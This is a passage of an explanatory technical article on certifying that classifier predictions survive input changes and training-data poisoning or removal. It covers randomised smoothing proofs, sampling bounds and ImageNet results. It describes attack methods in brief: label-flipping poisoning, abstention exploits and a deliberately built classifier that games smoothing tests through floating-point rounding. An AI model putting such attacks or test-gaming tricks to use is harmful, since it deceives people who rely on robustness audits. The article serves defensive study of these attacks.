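# Certifying that model predictions are stable under input changes and removed training data

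## What does it mean to prove that a prediction will not change?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as kinds of animal for photographs, or "approve" and "refuse" for loan applications. To build one, developers collect examples with known labels, called the training set, and run a procedure that adjusts a model's parameters until the model reproduces most of those labels. The prediction for a new input therefore depends on the input and, through the parameters, on the training set. A small change to either can change the prediction. A stability certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set will change a given prediction.

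Changes to the input are the better-known problem. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, reproduce the standard example, a photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after someone adds noise too faint to see. Changes to the training data can also alter a prediction. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, found that altering two labels in a training set of about 1,400 handwritten digits can lead a linear classifier to label a particular 0 as a 4. Deliberately inserting, removing or altering training data to change a model's behaviour is called poisoning. Training data also change for innocent reasons, as when someone asks a company to delete a photograph and the company retrains its model.

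For some years, researchers usually responded to altered inputs by building a defence, testing it against known attacks, and reporting that the attacks failed. Such tests show very little about whether the defence will withstand the next attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference, all published without proofs and meant to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on hiding the gradients that attackers follow, a tactic attackers can work around. So many image defences now exist that *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) made breaking them a benchmark for language models. Researchers turned to proofs largely to escape this cycle of new defences and new attacks.

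### The two questions

Write f for a trained classifier, x for an input and f(x) for the class that f returns. The question about inputs holds f fixed, picks a size r, and asks whether

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of how large a change is. An adversarial example is an x′ within the limit that makes the equation false. The certified radius of the prediction is the largest r for which someone has proved that no adversarial example exists.

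The question about training data holds x fixed and lets the model vary. Write D for the training set, f_D for the classifier that a given training procedure produces from D, and T(D) for the collection of altered datasets under consideration. The question is then whether

f_D′(x) = f_D(x) for every D′ in T(D).

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) states the problem in essentially this form and distinguishes several choices of T(D). Under removal, T(D) contains every dataset that remains after deleting up to k points. Under replacement, up to k points are swapped for arbitrary new ones, which gives an attacker much more freedom. In a milder version, up to k points stay in the dataset but change by a limited amount. The removal radius of a prediction is the number of training points whose removal provably leaves it unchanged after retraining. It does not cover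 insertions unless this is stated.

Both questions are hard because the prediction must stay the same for every nearby input or every nearby dataset. Infinitely many inputs lie near x. Removing points from D produces only finitely many datasets, but there are about 41 billion ways to delete four points from a thousand, and each needs its own training run. Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, put the practical limit of checking every case at three or four removals, even for datasets of moderate size.

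The model f_D depends on more than the dataset D. Training usually starts from random parameters and runs through the data in random order, so the same dataset can yield different models. Sosnin and colleagues assume that the starting parameters, the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate stay the same. If an engineer deletes ten records and retrains with a new random seed, their guarantee does not apply to the resulting model.

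### Measuring a change to an image

Two norms are common in this field. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one coordinate.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates the scale of l2 changes for images with pixel values rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1. An l2 change of 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 (the full range of a single colour value), 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. A radius means little without its norm, because the l2 and l-infinity norms can rank changes in opposite ways. In a 224 × 224 image with three colour values per pixel, shifting every value by one step out of 255 has an l-infinity size of 1/255 but an l2 size of about 1.5. Moving just one of those values from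 0 to 255 has a size of 1 in both norms.

Neither norm matches what a person would call a small change. Anderson and colleagues also show a stickered stop sign that any driver can still read but that networks misclassify. The stickers change a few patches a great deal, so the altered image usually falls well outside the radii that anyone can certify.

### Two cases with exact answers

A linear classifier for two classes computes the score w·x + b, with a weight vector w and a constant b, and returns the sign of the score. Add a change v to the input and the score moves by w·v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·v is at most ‖w‖ ‖v‖ in size, with both lengths in the l2 norm. The sign therefore cannot flip as long as

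‖v‖ < |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

The right-hand side is the distance from x to the boundary between the classes. It is also the largest possible radius, because a change of that length directly toward the boundary reaches it. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 20 and the length of w is 5, so the certified radius is 4. For an l-infinity change, the divisor is instead the sum of the absolute weights, 7, and the radius drops to about 2.86.

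The length ‖w‖ is the Lipschitz constant of the score, which is the largest ratio between the change in a function's output and the change in its input. We can certify a prediction if we know how far its score is from the boundary and how fast the score can change. Lipschitz constants play the same role in harder cases.

For training data, the simplest exact case is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores the training set and gives each new input the label of the closest stored point. Suppose the three training points closest to x are labelled "cat" and the fourth is labelled "dog". If any two points are deleted, at least one of the three "cat" points remains and is closer to x than the "dog" point, so the prediction is still "cat". Deleting all three changes the prediction to "dog", so the removal radius is 2. Some authors would instead report 3, the smallest number of deletions that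 changes the prediction. Gupta and colleagues point out that both conventions are in use, so figures from different papers can differ by one even when the results agree.

Now allow insertions. A single new "dog" placed right next to x changes the answer, and the number of tolerable changes falls from 2 to 0. A vote helps. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, study classifiers that poll the k nearest points. One altered training point can at worst take a vote from the leading label and hand it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. With s_a votes for the leader and s_b for the runner-up, the answer therefore survives

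⌈(s_a − s_b) / 2⌉ − 1

added, removed or modified points, apart from a small adjustment for ties. One neighbour gives 0, in agreement with the inserted dog. Three neighbours, all cats, give 1.

### Bounds from below and from above

Exact answers like these are rare. For all but small neural networks, it is usually infeasible to compute the smallest change that alters a prediction, so people bound it. A certificate at radius r proves that no change of size up to r alters the prediction, so r is a lower bound on the smallest change that does. A successful attack finds a change that alters the prediction, and the size of that change is an upper bound. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, describes attack and verification as approaching the same quantity from two sides. Nobody knows whether a change whose size lies between the two bounds can alter the prediction. When a method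 fails to certify a prediction, an attack may exist or the proof may be too loose.

That gap can be very large, as Gupta and colleagues show for a problem as simple as flipping labels for a linear classifier. They prove that finding the minimum number of flips is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method exists unless one exists for a whole family of notoriously hard problems. So they compute a lower and an upper bound instead. For the lower bound, they split the training set into parts, solve each part exactly, and add up the results. The sum is a lower bound because a classifier that gives the wanted answer on the whole set also gives it on every part, and so needs at least the minimum number of flips in each. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test point with the wrong label, train a new classifier on the result, and count the original training points it gets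 wrong, since those are the points whose labels need to be flipped to produce that classifier.

| Dataset | Training points | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Wrong answer obtained on retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0 or 4 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.79 | 17% |
| Essay scoring, word counts | 11,678 | 0.00 | 495.90 | 21% |
| Emotion in text, BERT features | 11,678 | 560.45 | 2,153.26 | 97% |
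| Census income | 80,136 | 87.19 | 2,542.06 | 33% |

For the essays, the proof rules out no attacks, although the best attack needs about 500 flips. Individual test points also vary widely around the averages. On the census data, the median lower bound is 0, but the bound exceeds 500 for 5% of test points.

In the last column, Gupta and colleagues ask whether some linear classifier fits all the altered labels and gives the wrong answer at x. They do not ask whether a particular training procedure would find that classifier, and on the digits the training procedure mostly did not. A procedure that tolerates a few training errors could also change its answer after fewer label flips than the lower bound. Their numbers therefore bound a property of the data and the family of linear classifiers, which is somewhat different from the stability of f_D(x).

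### Sound, complete, and certain to what degree

A method is sound if it never certifies a prediction that an allowed change can alter. It is complete if it certifies every prediction that no allowed change can alter. Soundness makes a certificate a proof, even if the method is incomplete. Most practical methods are incomplete, so they leave some stable predictions uncertified.

*Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) gives a small example of the usual trade of completeness for speed. Suppose an input's three nearest neighbours have the labels a, a and b. There are six ways to remove one or two of these neighbours, but only four if we count just how many of each label are removed. On larger problems, working with counts instead of subsets greatly reduces the computation. The quick check built on this idea is sound but incomplete, so "True" guarantees that the prediction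 will not change, while "False" is inconclusive and requires further checking.

Complete verification takes a lot of computation. For neural networks, Li and colleagues report that it is NP-complete, and that no efficient method can guarantee a fixed fraction of the true radius unless P = NP. For changes to the training data, *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, February 2026) introduced the first method that is both sound and complete for ordinary gradient-based training. The method writes the altered data, every training step and the final predictions as one large optimisation problem and passes it to a solver. Each feasible solution the solver finds is a working attack. The solver also maintains a bound on how good any solution could be, and that bound is a certificate. When the best solution found reaches the bound,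 the answer is exact.

The solver reached the exact answer only on very small problems. With a single linear layer, 100 training points and an hour of computing, it did so for up to five flipped labels. For six or more, it still produced a sound bound. Older incomplete methods certified nothing in the same tests, which Sosnin and colleagues attribute to the datasets being smaller than those methods were built for.

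Certificates also differ in how certain they are. A sound deterministic method never certifies a prediction wrongly, while a probabilistic one may do so with a probability of at most α, which is chosen in advance. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) applies one method of each kind to small colour images. The deterministic test certifies an image only if the true class provably keeps a higher score than every other class. The probabilistic test, randomised smoothing, runs the classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of the image, with α = 0.001, and derives a radius from how often the most frequent class appears. If the lower bound on that frequency is below one half, the method abstains, returning neither an answer nor a radius.

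With an α of 0.001, each certification run has at most a one in a thousand chance of returning a radius that is too large because of the random noise it draws. If the radius is correct, no change inside it alters the prediction, so α is not the fraction of changes that get through. Over a test set of 10,000 images, about ten certificates could still be false.

### Unchanged does not mean correct

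A certificate proves that a prediction will not change, but not that it is correct. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything has an infinite certified radius at every input, and its removal radius is as large as its training set. If a network mistakes a truck for a ship, a large radius only means that the mistake will persist through large changes to the image or the removal of many training examples.

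For this reason, researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a given radius. Abstentions count as failures. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 65.08% at an l-infinity radius of 2/255, for a network that classifies 79.21% of unaltered images correctly. At 8/255, certified accuracy is 35.84% and accuracy on unaltered images is 53.69%. The gaps of about 14 and 18 points include images whose predictions an attacker could change and images whose predictions are stable but for which the proof was not tight enough to show it.

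An attacker who tampers with inputs can choose a separate change for each one, but an attacker who poisons the training data must choose one altered dataset for all test inputs. Certifying each input separately therefore gives a valid lower bound on accuracy over the whole test set, but the bound can be lower than the true worst case. Jia and colleagues describe two test inputs for which an attacker who can make three changes to the training data can flip either prediction but not both. Neither prediction can be certified on its own, so the certified accuracy is 0, although the true worst-case accuracy is one half.

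### Promises that resemble each other

Much of the literature on deleted data is about certified removal, also called certified unlearning, rather than whether a prediction stays the same. Certified removal guarantees that a model updated to delete data is statistically close to one retrained without that data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) introduced the definition. The guarantee protects the person whose data is deleted, because anyone who inspects the updated model can learn little about the deleted record.

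In the example of the three cats and the dog, suppose the owners of all three cat pictures ask for deletion. The operator erases the pictures from the store and nothing of them remains. As Guo and colleagues observe, removal from a nearest-neighbour classifier is exact and takes very little computation. But the prediction at x changes from "cat" to "dog". Predictions can also stay almost the same when removal is incomplete. Guo and colleagues consider a linear model in which each training point has a coordinate to itself. An update that leaves a small non-zero weight on one coordinate hardly changes any prediction, but it reveals that the corresponding point was in the training set.

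Their definition takes its form from differential privacy, a standard limit on what the output of a computation can reveal about any single record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one point and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Small ε and δ mean that one record barely affects the distribution of outputs. Certified removal requires the same kind of closeness between the updated model and one retrained without the record. A differentially private training procedure satisfies this requirement without any update, since no single record had much influence on the model.

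Several kinds of stability certificate use this privacy inequality. Suppose M trains a model and returns its class for x, with probability p for the most likely class and q for the runner-up. If one training point changes, the inequality guarantees that the originally most likely class still has probability at least e^(−ε)(p − δ), and that any other class has probability at most e^ε q + δ. As long as the first bound exceeds the second, the most likely class stays the same. With p = 0.8, q = 0.2 and δ = 0, this holds for any ε below about 0.69. The guarantee covers only the most likely class, so a single random run may still return a different one.

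Algorithmic stability, a much older and similar-sounding idea from statistics, can also hold when removing a single training point would change the prediction. In *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, Barber and Samworth (2026) define a common version for outputs between 0 and 1 as the average squared change in the output when one training point is dropped at random. They stress that this is an average notion. If one point among a thousand moves the output from 0 to 1 and the other 999 have no effect, the average is 0.001, which looks very stable, even though the prediction's removal radius is 0.

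Real data do contain such extreme points. Azar and colleagues prove that removing any small fraction of the data, even one chosen adversarially, barely changes the result of ordinary least-squares regression, the most common way of fitting a line to data, provided the data are independent and free of extreme values. Yet earlier audits of published economic studies had found small groups of observations whose removal reversed the sign of the estimated effect. When Azar and colleagues examined these observations in a study of cash transfers, they found that many had outcomes five or ten standard deviations above the mean, and some more than twenty.

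## How does randomised smoothing turn noise into a guarantee?

For a linear classifier, the certified radius is the distance from the input to the boundary between the classes. Nobody can compute this distance for a large neural network, because the boundary is irregular and lies in a space with one dimension for each pixel value in the image. Randomised smoothing instead certifies a new classifier built from the network. This classifier adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Even if the network's own boundary is very irregular, the share of noisy copies assigned to each class changes only gradually as the input moves, which makes it possible to prove a radius within which the most common answer stays the same.

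### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be the base classifier, which can be any trained model. The noise ε is Gaussian: every coordinate of the input receives its own independent normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g is then

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest.

Write p_A for the probability of the most likely class, A, and p_B for the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A at every input whose l2 distance from x is less than

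R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back to the corresponding t. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With only two classes, p_B equals 1 − p_A. The normal curve is symmetric, so Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A) and the formula simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

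With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 if 90% of the noisy copies get the answer A and 1.16 if 99% do. The radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. This is reasonable because Gaussian noise reaches every part of the space, so f can return A with probability 1 only if it returns A almost everywhere.

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. In a 224 × 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical l2 length of about 194, more than a hundred times the radius of 1.16. But the noise is spread over all 150,528 coordinates, and its standard deviation along any single direction is only 0.5. The proof depends only on the noise along the direction of the attacker's change.

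### Proof for two classes

Suppose f returns A on noisy copies of x with probability p. An attacker then moves the input by δ, a change of length d, so the noisy copies scatter around x + δ instead of x. We know nothing about f except p, so to bound how far A's share of the vote can fall, we have to assume the worst f consistent with p.

Think of f as a region, the set of points where it returns A. This region contains a share p of the old noise, the noise around x. The worst region is the one that contains as little as possible of the new noise, around x + δ. At each point z, compare the two by the ratio of their densities, new over old. For Gaussian noise this ratio works out to

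exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − d²/(2σ²) ).

We build the worst region, S, by adding points from the lowest ratio upwards until S contains a share p of the old noise. Let t be the highest ratio in S.

Among regions that contain at least a share p of the old noise, none contains less of the new noise than S. If Q is another such region, the part of Q outside S contains at least as much old noise as the part of S outside Q. Every point in the first part has a ratio above t, and every point in the second has a ratio of at most t, so replacing S with Q never lowers the share of new noise. This is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to decide which of two distributions a sample came from. The argument so far hardly depends on the noise being Gaussian, and researchers have adapted it to other kinds of noise, such as randomly deleting words from a prompt or points from a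 training set.

With Gaussian noise, S has a very simple shape. The ratio depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. So S is a half-space: everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The noise along that direction is normal with standard deviation σ, so for S to contain a share p of it, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the input by d straight toward the boundary leaves a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) − d, and A's share of the vote becomes

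Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ ).

This is above one half exactly when d < σΦ⁻¹(p), which proves the theorem. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a change of length 0.3 can lower the vote for A to about 75% but no further. Lowering it to 50% takes a change of length 0.64.

With more than two classes, the worst case includes a second half-space on the far side of x, which contains a share p_B of the noise and is assigned to the runner-up, B. Moving the input takes votes from A and gives votes to B. The two classes tie when Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ = Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ, and solving for d gives the formula for R. The radius can depend heavily on p_B. If A gets 60% of the vote and σ is 0.5, the radius is 0.13 when all the other votes go to one class, but 0.38 when no other class gets more than 10%.

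Cohen and colleagues credit two later papers with another way to see the result. It applies Φ⁻¹ to A's share of the vote to get a score, which has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any f. At x the score is Φ⁻¹(p), and in the two-class case the prediction flips when the score reaches 0. Dividing the score at x by this bound gives the radius σΦ⁻¹(p), just as dividing by ‖w‖ gave the radius of a linear classifier.

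### What "tight" means here

Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can improve the formula without more information about f. For any input change longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed prediction changes. The half-spaces above define such a classifier.

Issuing a certificate requires running the model but not knowing its weights or architecture, because the proof covers every function from inputs to classes, even a random one, and uses only how often f returns each class under noise. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) point out in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that smoothing can therefore be used on large modern networks and even on systems that outsiders can only reach through an API.

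For a given network, though, the true radius of g may be much larger than R. But the formula gives the exact radius for a two-class linear classifier, which smoothing leaves unchanged. In the earlier example, with the input at a distance of 4 from the boundary, noise with σ = 4 gives p_A = Φ(1), or about 0.84, and a radius of 4 · 1 = 4.

At the other extreme, Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier on the number line that returns −1 on an interval around 0 and 1 everywhere else. If the interval runs from −0.6 to 0.6 and σ = 1, the noisy input at x = 0 lands outside the interval about 55% of the time, so g returns 1 and the theorem certifies a radius of 0.12. At every other x, the noisy input lands outside even more often, so g returns 1 everywhere and its true radius is infinite.

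Extra measurements can close part of this gap. According to *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022), several groups have certified larger radii by also measuring how the vote shares change as the input moves slightly (first- or second-order information).

The certificate covers the smoothed classifier g but not the base classifier f, as the number-line example shows. At x = 0, f returns −1 while g returns 1. At x = 0.59, f still returns −1, but a change of 0.02 flips its prediction. If a company certifies the smoothed version of its network but runs the base network once on each clean image to save time, it has no guarantee for the answers it gives out.

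### From differential privacy to the exact radius

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea with a system called PixelDP, which treats an image as a database whose records are its pixels. Adding noise makes the prediction differentially private with respect to small changes in the image, so the privacy inequality yields a certificate just as it does for changed training data. PixelDP produced the first certificates for a large network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. It certified 60% accuracy against l2 changes of up to 0.1, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.5 points. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) replaced the privacy inequality with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two distributions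 are, and obtained larger radii from the same noise. Cohen and colleagues then derived the exact radius. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the three formulas give radii of about 0.20, 0.52 and 0.64 respectively.

The earlier privacy-based guarantee was loose because it summarised privacy in just two numbers, ε and δ. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from a newer definition of privacy, which limits how well any statistical test can tell two inputs apart, and derives exactly the radius of Cohen and colleagues.

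### Estimating the vote from samples

The theorem needs p_A, and for a neural network nobody can compute it exactly. People estimate it by running the network on random noisy copies, and the certificate has to allow for the error in that estimate. Cohen and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most frequent class as a guess for A.
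2. Draw a fresh and much larger set of n noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how many of them f assigns to the guessed class.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p_A that is correct with probability at least 1 − α, with α usually 0.001.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second set of noisy copies has to be fresh because the class that wins the first count may lead partly by chance, and reusing the same copies would then inflate the radius. The first set needs only 100 copies because a wrong guess does not make the guarantee unsound. If the guessed class is not the true winner, its true share is at most one half, so a correct lower bound is also at most one half and the procedure abstains.

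Most people use the Clopper–Pearson bound in the third step. If the guessed class came up k times, the bound is the largest value of p for which a count of k or more has probability at most α. The procedure has barely changed since 2019. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), on protecting the digital fingerprints that services use to recognise known images, uses the same two-sample procedure and bound.

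When the majority is moderate, sampling error reduces the certified radius only a little. Suppose the classifier gives 90% of 100,000 noisy copies the same label. The lower bound on that label's probability is about 0.897, and with σ = 0.5, using this bound instead of 0.9 reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.63. With 1,000 copies and the same vote share, the bound is about 0.867 and the radius 0.56.

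We need far fewer copies to predict the class than to certify a radius. Cohen and colleagues compare the two most frequent classes and test whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced a lead that large. With 100 copies split between two classes and α = 0.001, the winner needs at least 67 votes; otherwise the procedure abstains. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

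An attacker can exploit abstention. A change slightly shorter than the certified radius can push A's share to just above one half, where g still returns A in theory but no realistic number of copies will confirm it. The remedy is to demand a margin. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, give the radius within which A's share stays above any chosen threshold τ:

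σ · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the vote stays above one half when the input moves by up to 1.16, and above 70% when it moves by up to 0.90. Delattre and colleagues use thresholds well below one half for a safety filter, which flags an input as unsafe even when only a small share of its noisy copies look unsafe. An attacker then has to move the input further to get it past the filter, but a low threshold will presumably flag more harmless inputs too.

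### A limit on the radius

Sampling hurts most where the vote is nearly unanimous. Suppose all n copies get the answer A. If the true probability is p, this happens with probability pⁿ, so at confidence 1 − α we can only rule out values of p for which pⁿ is at most α. The lower bound is therefore α^(1/n), and the largest radius the procedure can ever return is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For α = 0.001 this gives:

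| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p_A | Largest radius | With σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

With 100,000 noisy copies, the largest radius that can be certified is 3.81σ, even for a classifier that always answers "cat" and so has an infinite true radius. Certifying 4σ would take about 218,000 copies, and 5σ about 24 million. In practice, certifying large changes requires more noise, which makes the images harder to recognise.

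*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) reduces the number of noisy copies needed by improving the statistics. The Clopper–Pearson bound is slightly too cautious because a count can only take n + 1 different values, and a randomised version removes the slack. Most of the reduction comes from deciding during sampling when to stop. Often we only need to know whether an input is stable at one given radius, which means testing whether p_A exceeds a known value. Voráček's method places imaginary bets on each new answer, at odds that would be fair if p_A equalled some candidate value. Nobody can expect to profit from fair bets, so the method rules out that candidate once the winnings pass 1/α times the starting stake. The error probability stays below α no matter when the sampling stops. On CIFAR-10, deciding whether an image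 was stable at radius 0.5 took 531 copies on average, against 1,976 for an earlier scheme that also adapts the number of copies and 100,000 for the standard procedure.

### What can still go wrong

The failure probability α limits the chance that the lower bound comes out above the true p_A. Making α much smaller reduces the radius only slightly. If all 100,000 copies agree, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest radius from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. The failure probability also has little effect on certified accuracy over a test set. Cohen and colleagues give a formula that converts the measured share of certified images into a lower bound on the true share. If 49% of 500 images are certified, the lower bound is 48% at 99.9% confidence.

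The guarantee applies to a single run of the procedure, with settings fixed in advance. If 100,000 noisy copies fall just short, an engineer cannot simply draw more and test again, because, as Voráček explains, the first test has already used up the permitted failure probability. Running the certification ten times and keeping the best radius can raise the chance of a false certificate from 0.1% to about 1%.

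Rounding can also break the guarantee, because the theorem assumes exact arithmetic. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a one-line classifier that exploits this. It subtracts a fixed number a from its input, adds a back, and checks whether the result equals the input. This practically always holds when the computer produced the input by adding noise to a, but it held only 46% of the time for noisy copies of 0. With σ = 0.5 and a = 210/255, the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around a, yet the smoothed prediction changes at 0, only about 0.82 away. A version for images had 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

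Such a classifier would have to be built deliberately, and Voráček and Hein worry that a company might do so to pass a robustness test. They compare this to the carmakers whose engines detected emissions tests. They also provide a sound version of the procedure, which adds practically no computation for images because pixels take only 256 values. On the ordinary classifiers they tried, its certificates were nearly the same as the usual ones. The rounding problem therefore seems to matter mainly when the model's supplier has a reason to cheat.

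### The 2019 results on ImageNet

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is only useful if that classifier classifies noisy images correctly. Networks trained only on clean photographs usually do not. Lecuyer and colleagues found that certified accuracy dropped to nearly zero when they left the noise out of training. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on images with added noise, using the same σ as for certification. They then certified 500 ImageNet test images, using 100,000 noisy copies of each and α = 0.001.

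| Noise σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% | 3.81 |

The zeros come from the limit on the radius and don't measure how stable the networks are. With σ = 0.5, for instance, 29% of the images still had a certificate at radius 1.5, but none could have one at 2.0, even if the network gave every noisy copy the same label. (The original paper's summary table pairs radius 2.0 with σ = 0.5, which must be a mistake, since the detailed results give the 19% to σ = 1.) Certifying larger radii requires more noise, which reduces accuracy. In the second column, accuracy on unaltered images falls by 23 points from σ = 0.25 to σ = 1.

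At the time, no other kind of certificate had worked on full-size ImageNet images. Better base classifiers have since raised the figures a good deal, though large radii remain hard to certify in high dimensions.

### The cost of a certificate

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time, while a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. Computing the vote is still the most computationally demanding step. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, say it usually takes tens of thousands of network runs per input. They replace most of the sampling with a calculation on the network's output probabilities, and report using nearly ten times less computation. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second model to estimate the vote directly, then calibrates its estimates so that the radii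 tend to be too small rather than too large.

Zargarbashi and colleagues need even fewer model runs because they accept a weaker guarantee. They use a simple test, such as whether the top class's score exceeds a threshold, which they set using a sample of typical inputs. On ImageNet, at the small radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of images with 2,000 runs each, while 56% passed the simple test with 51 runs each. However, the test limits errors only on average. Over many future inputs, at most 5% should be ones that pass even though an attacker has changed the prediction. An ordinary smoothing certificate limits the chance of error separately for every input, including unusual ones that an attacker might seek out.

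## How much accuracy can smoothing certify for images, and what limits it?

The radius of a smoothing certificate depends on the network only through how it classifies noisy copies of the image. To certify more images, developers need a network that still classifies them correctly under heavy noise. They can train it on noisy images, add images altered by an attacker to that training, or remove most of the noise before the network classifies the image. The proof holds in all three cases because it covers any base classifier.

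### Training on noisy and altered images

Cohen and colleagues trained all the weights of their network on noisy photographs, which takes a lot of computing for today's much larger networks. Fu and Wang (2024), in *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, instead froze a large pretrained vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and trained only small added components on noisy images. On ImageNet, they report certified accuracy comparable to that of a diffusion-based denoiser (described below), while training about a thousandth as many parameters.

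In adversarial training, developers search for a small change to each training image that makes the current network fail, then train the network on the altered image. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, adapted this to smoothing by attacking the vote instead of the base classifier. Cohen and colleagues had tried an attack that maximises the average loss over noisy copies, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, but it worked poorly. Salman and colleagues instead average the probability over the noisy copies and then take the logarithm.

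An attack may choose a different input change depending on whether it averages the losses or the probabilities over the noisy copies. Suppose an attacker has two possible changes. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on half the copies and 0.0001 on the other half, and the second gives it 0.3 on every copy. The older attack picks the first change because its average loss is 4.7, compared with 1.2 for the second. The newer attack picks the second because it lowers the average probability to 0.30, compared with 0.45 for the first, and so does more damage to the vote.

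During training, Salman and colleagues estimated the average from one to eight noisy copies of each image. They raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% on ImageNet at an l2 radius of 0.5, and from 22% to 38% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.0. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably lower certified accuracy. Adversarial training provides no guarantee by itself, so they certified the trained network with the usual sampling procedure.

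### Removing the noise first

In 2020, Salman and co-authors put a denoiser, a network that estimates the original image from a noisy one, in front of an existing classifier. The proof applies to the two combined as one base classifier, so the existing classifier needs no retraining. Their custom denoisers were not very good, and certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 was only 33%.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised this to 71% with models they simply downloaded. Their denoiser was a diffusion model, an image generator trained to undo added noise. Such a model expects an image of the form √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise, where a falls as the noise grows, while smoothing produces x + σ · noise. Multiplying the smoothed image by √a makes the two match, provided that

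σ² = (1 − a) / a.

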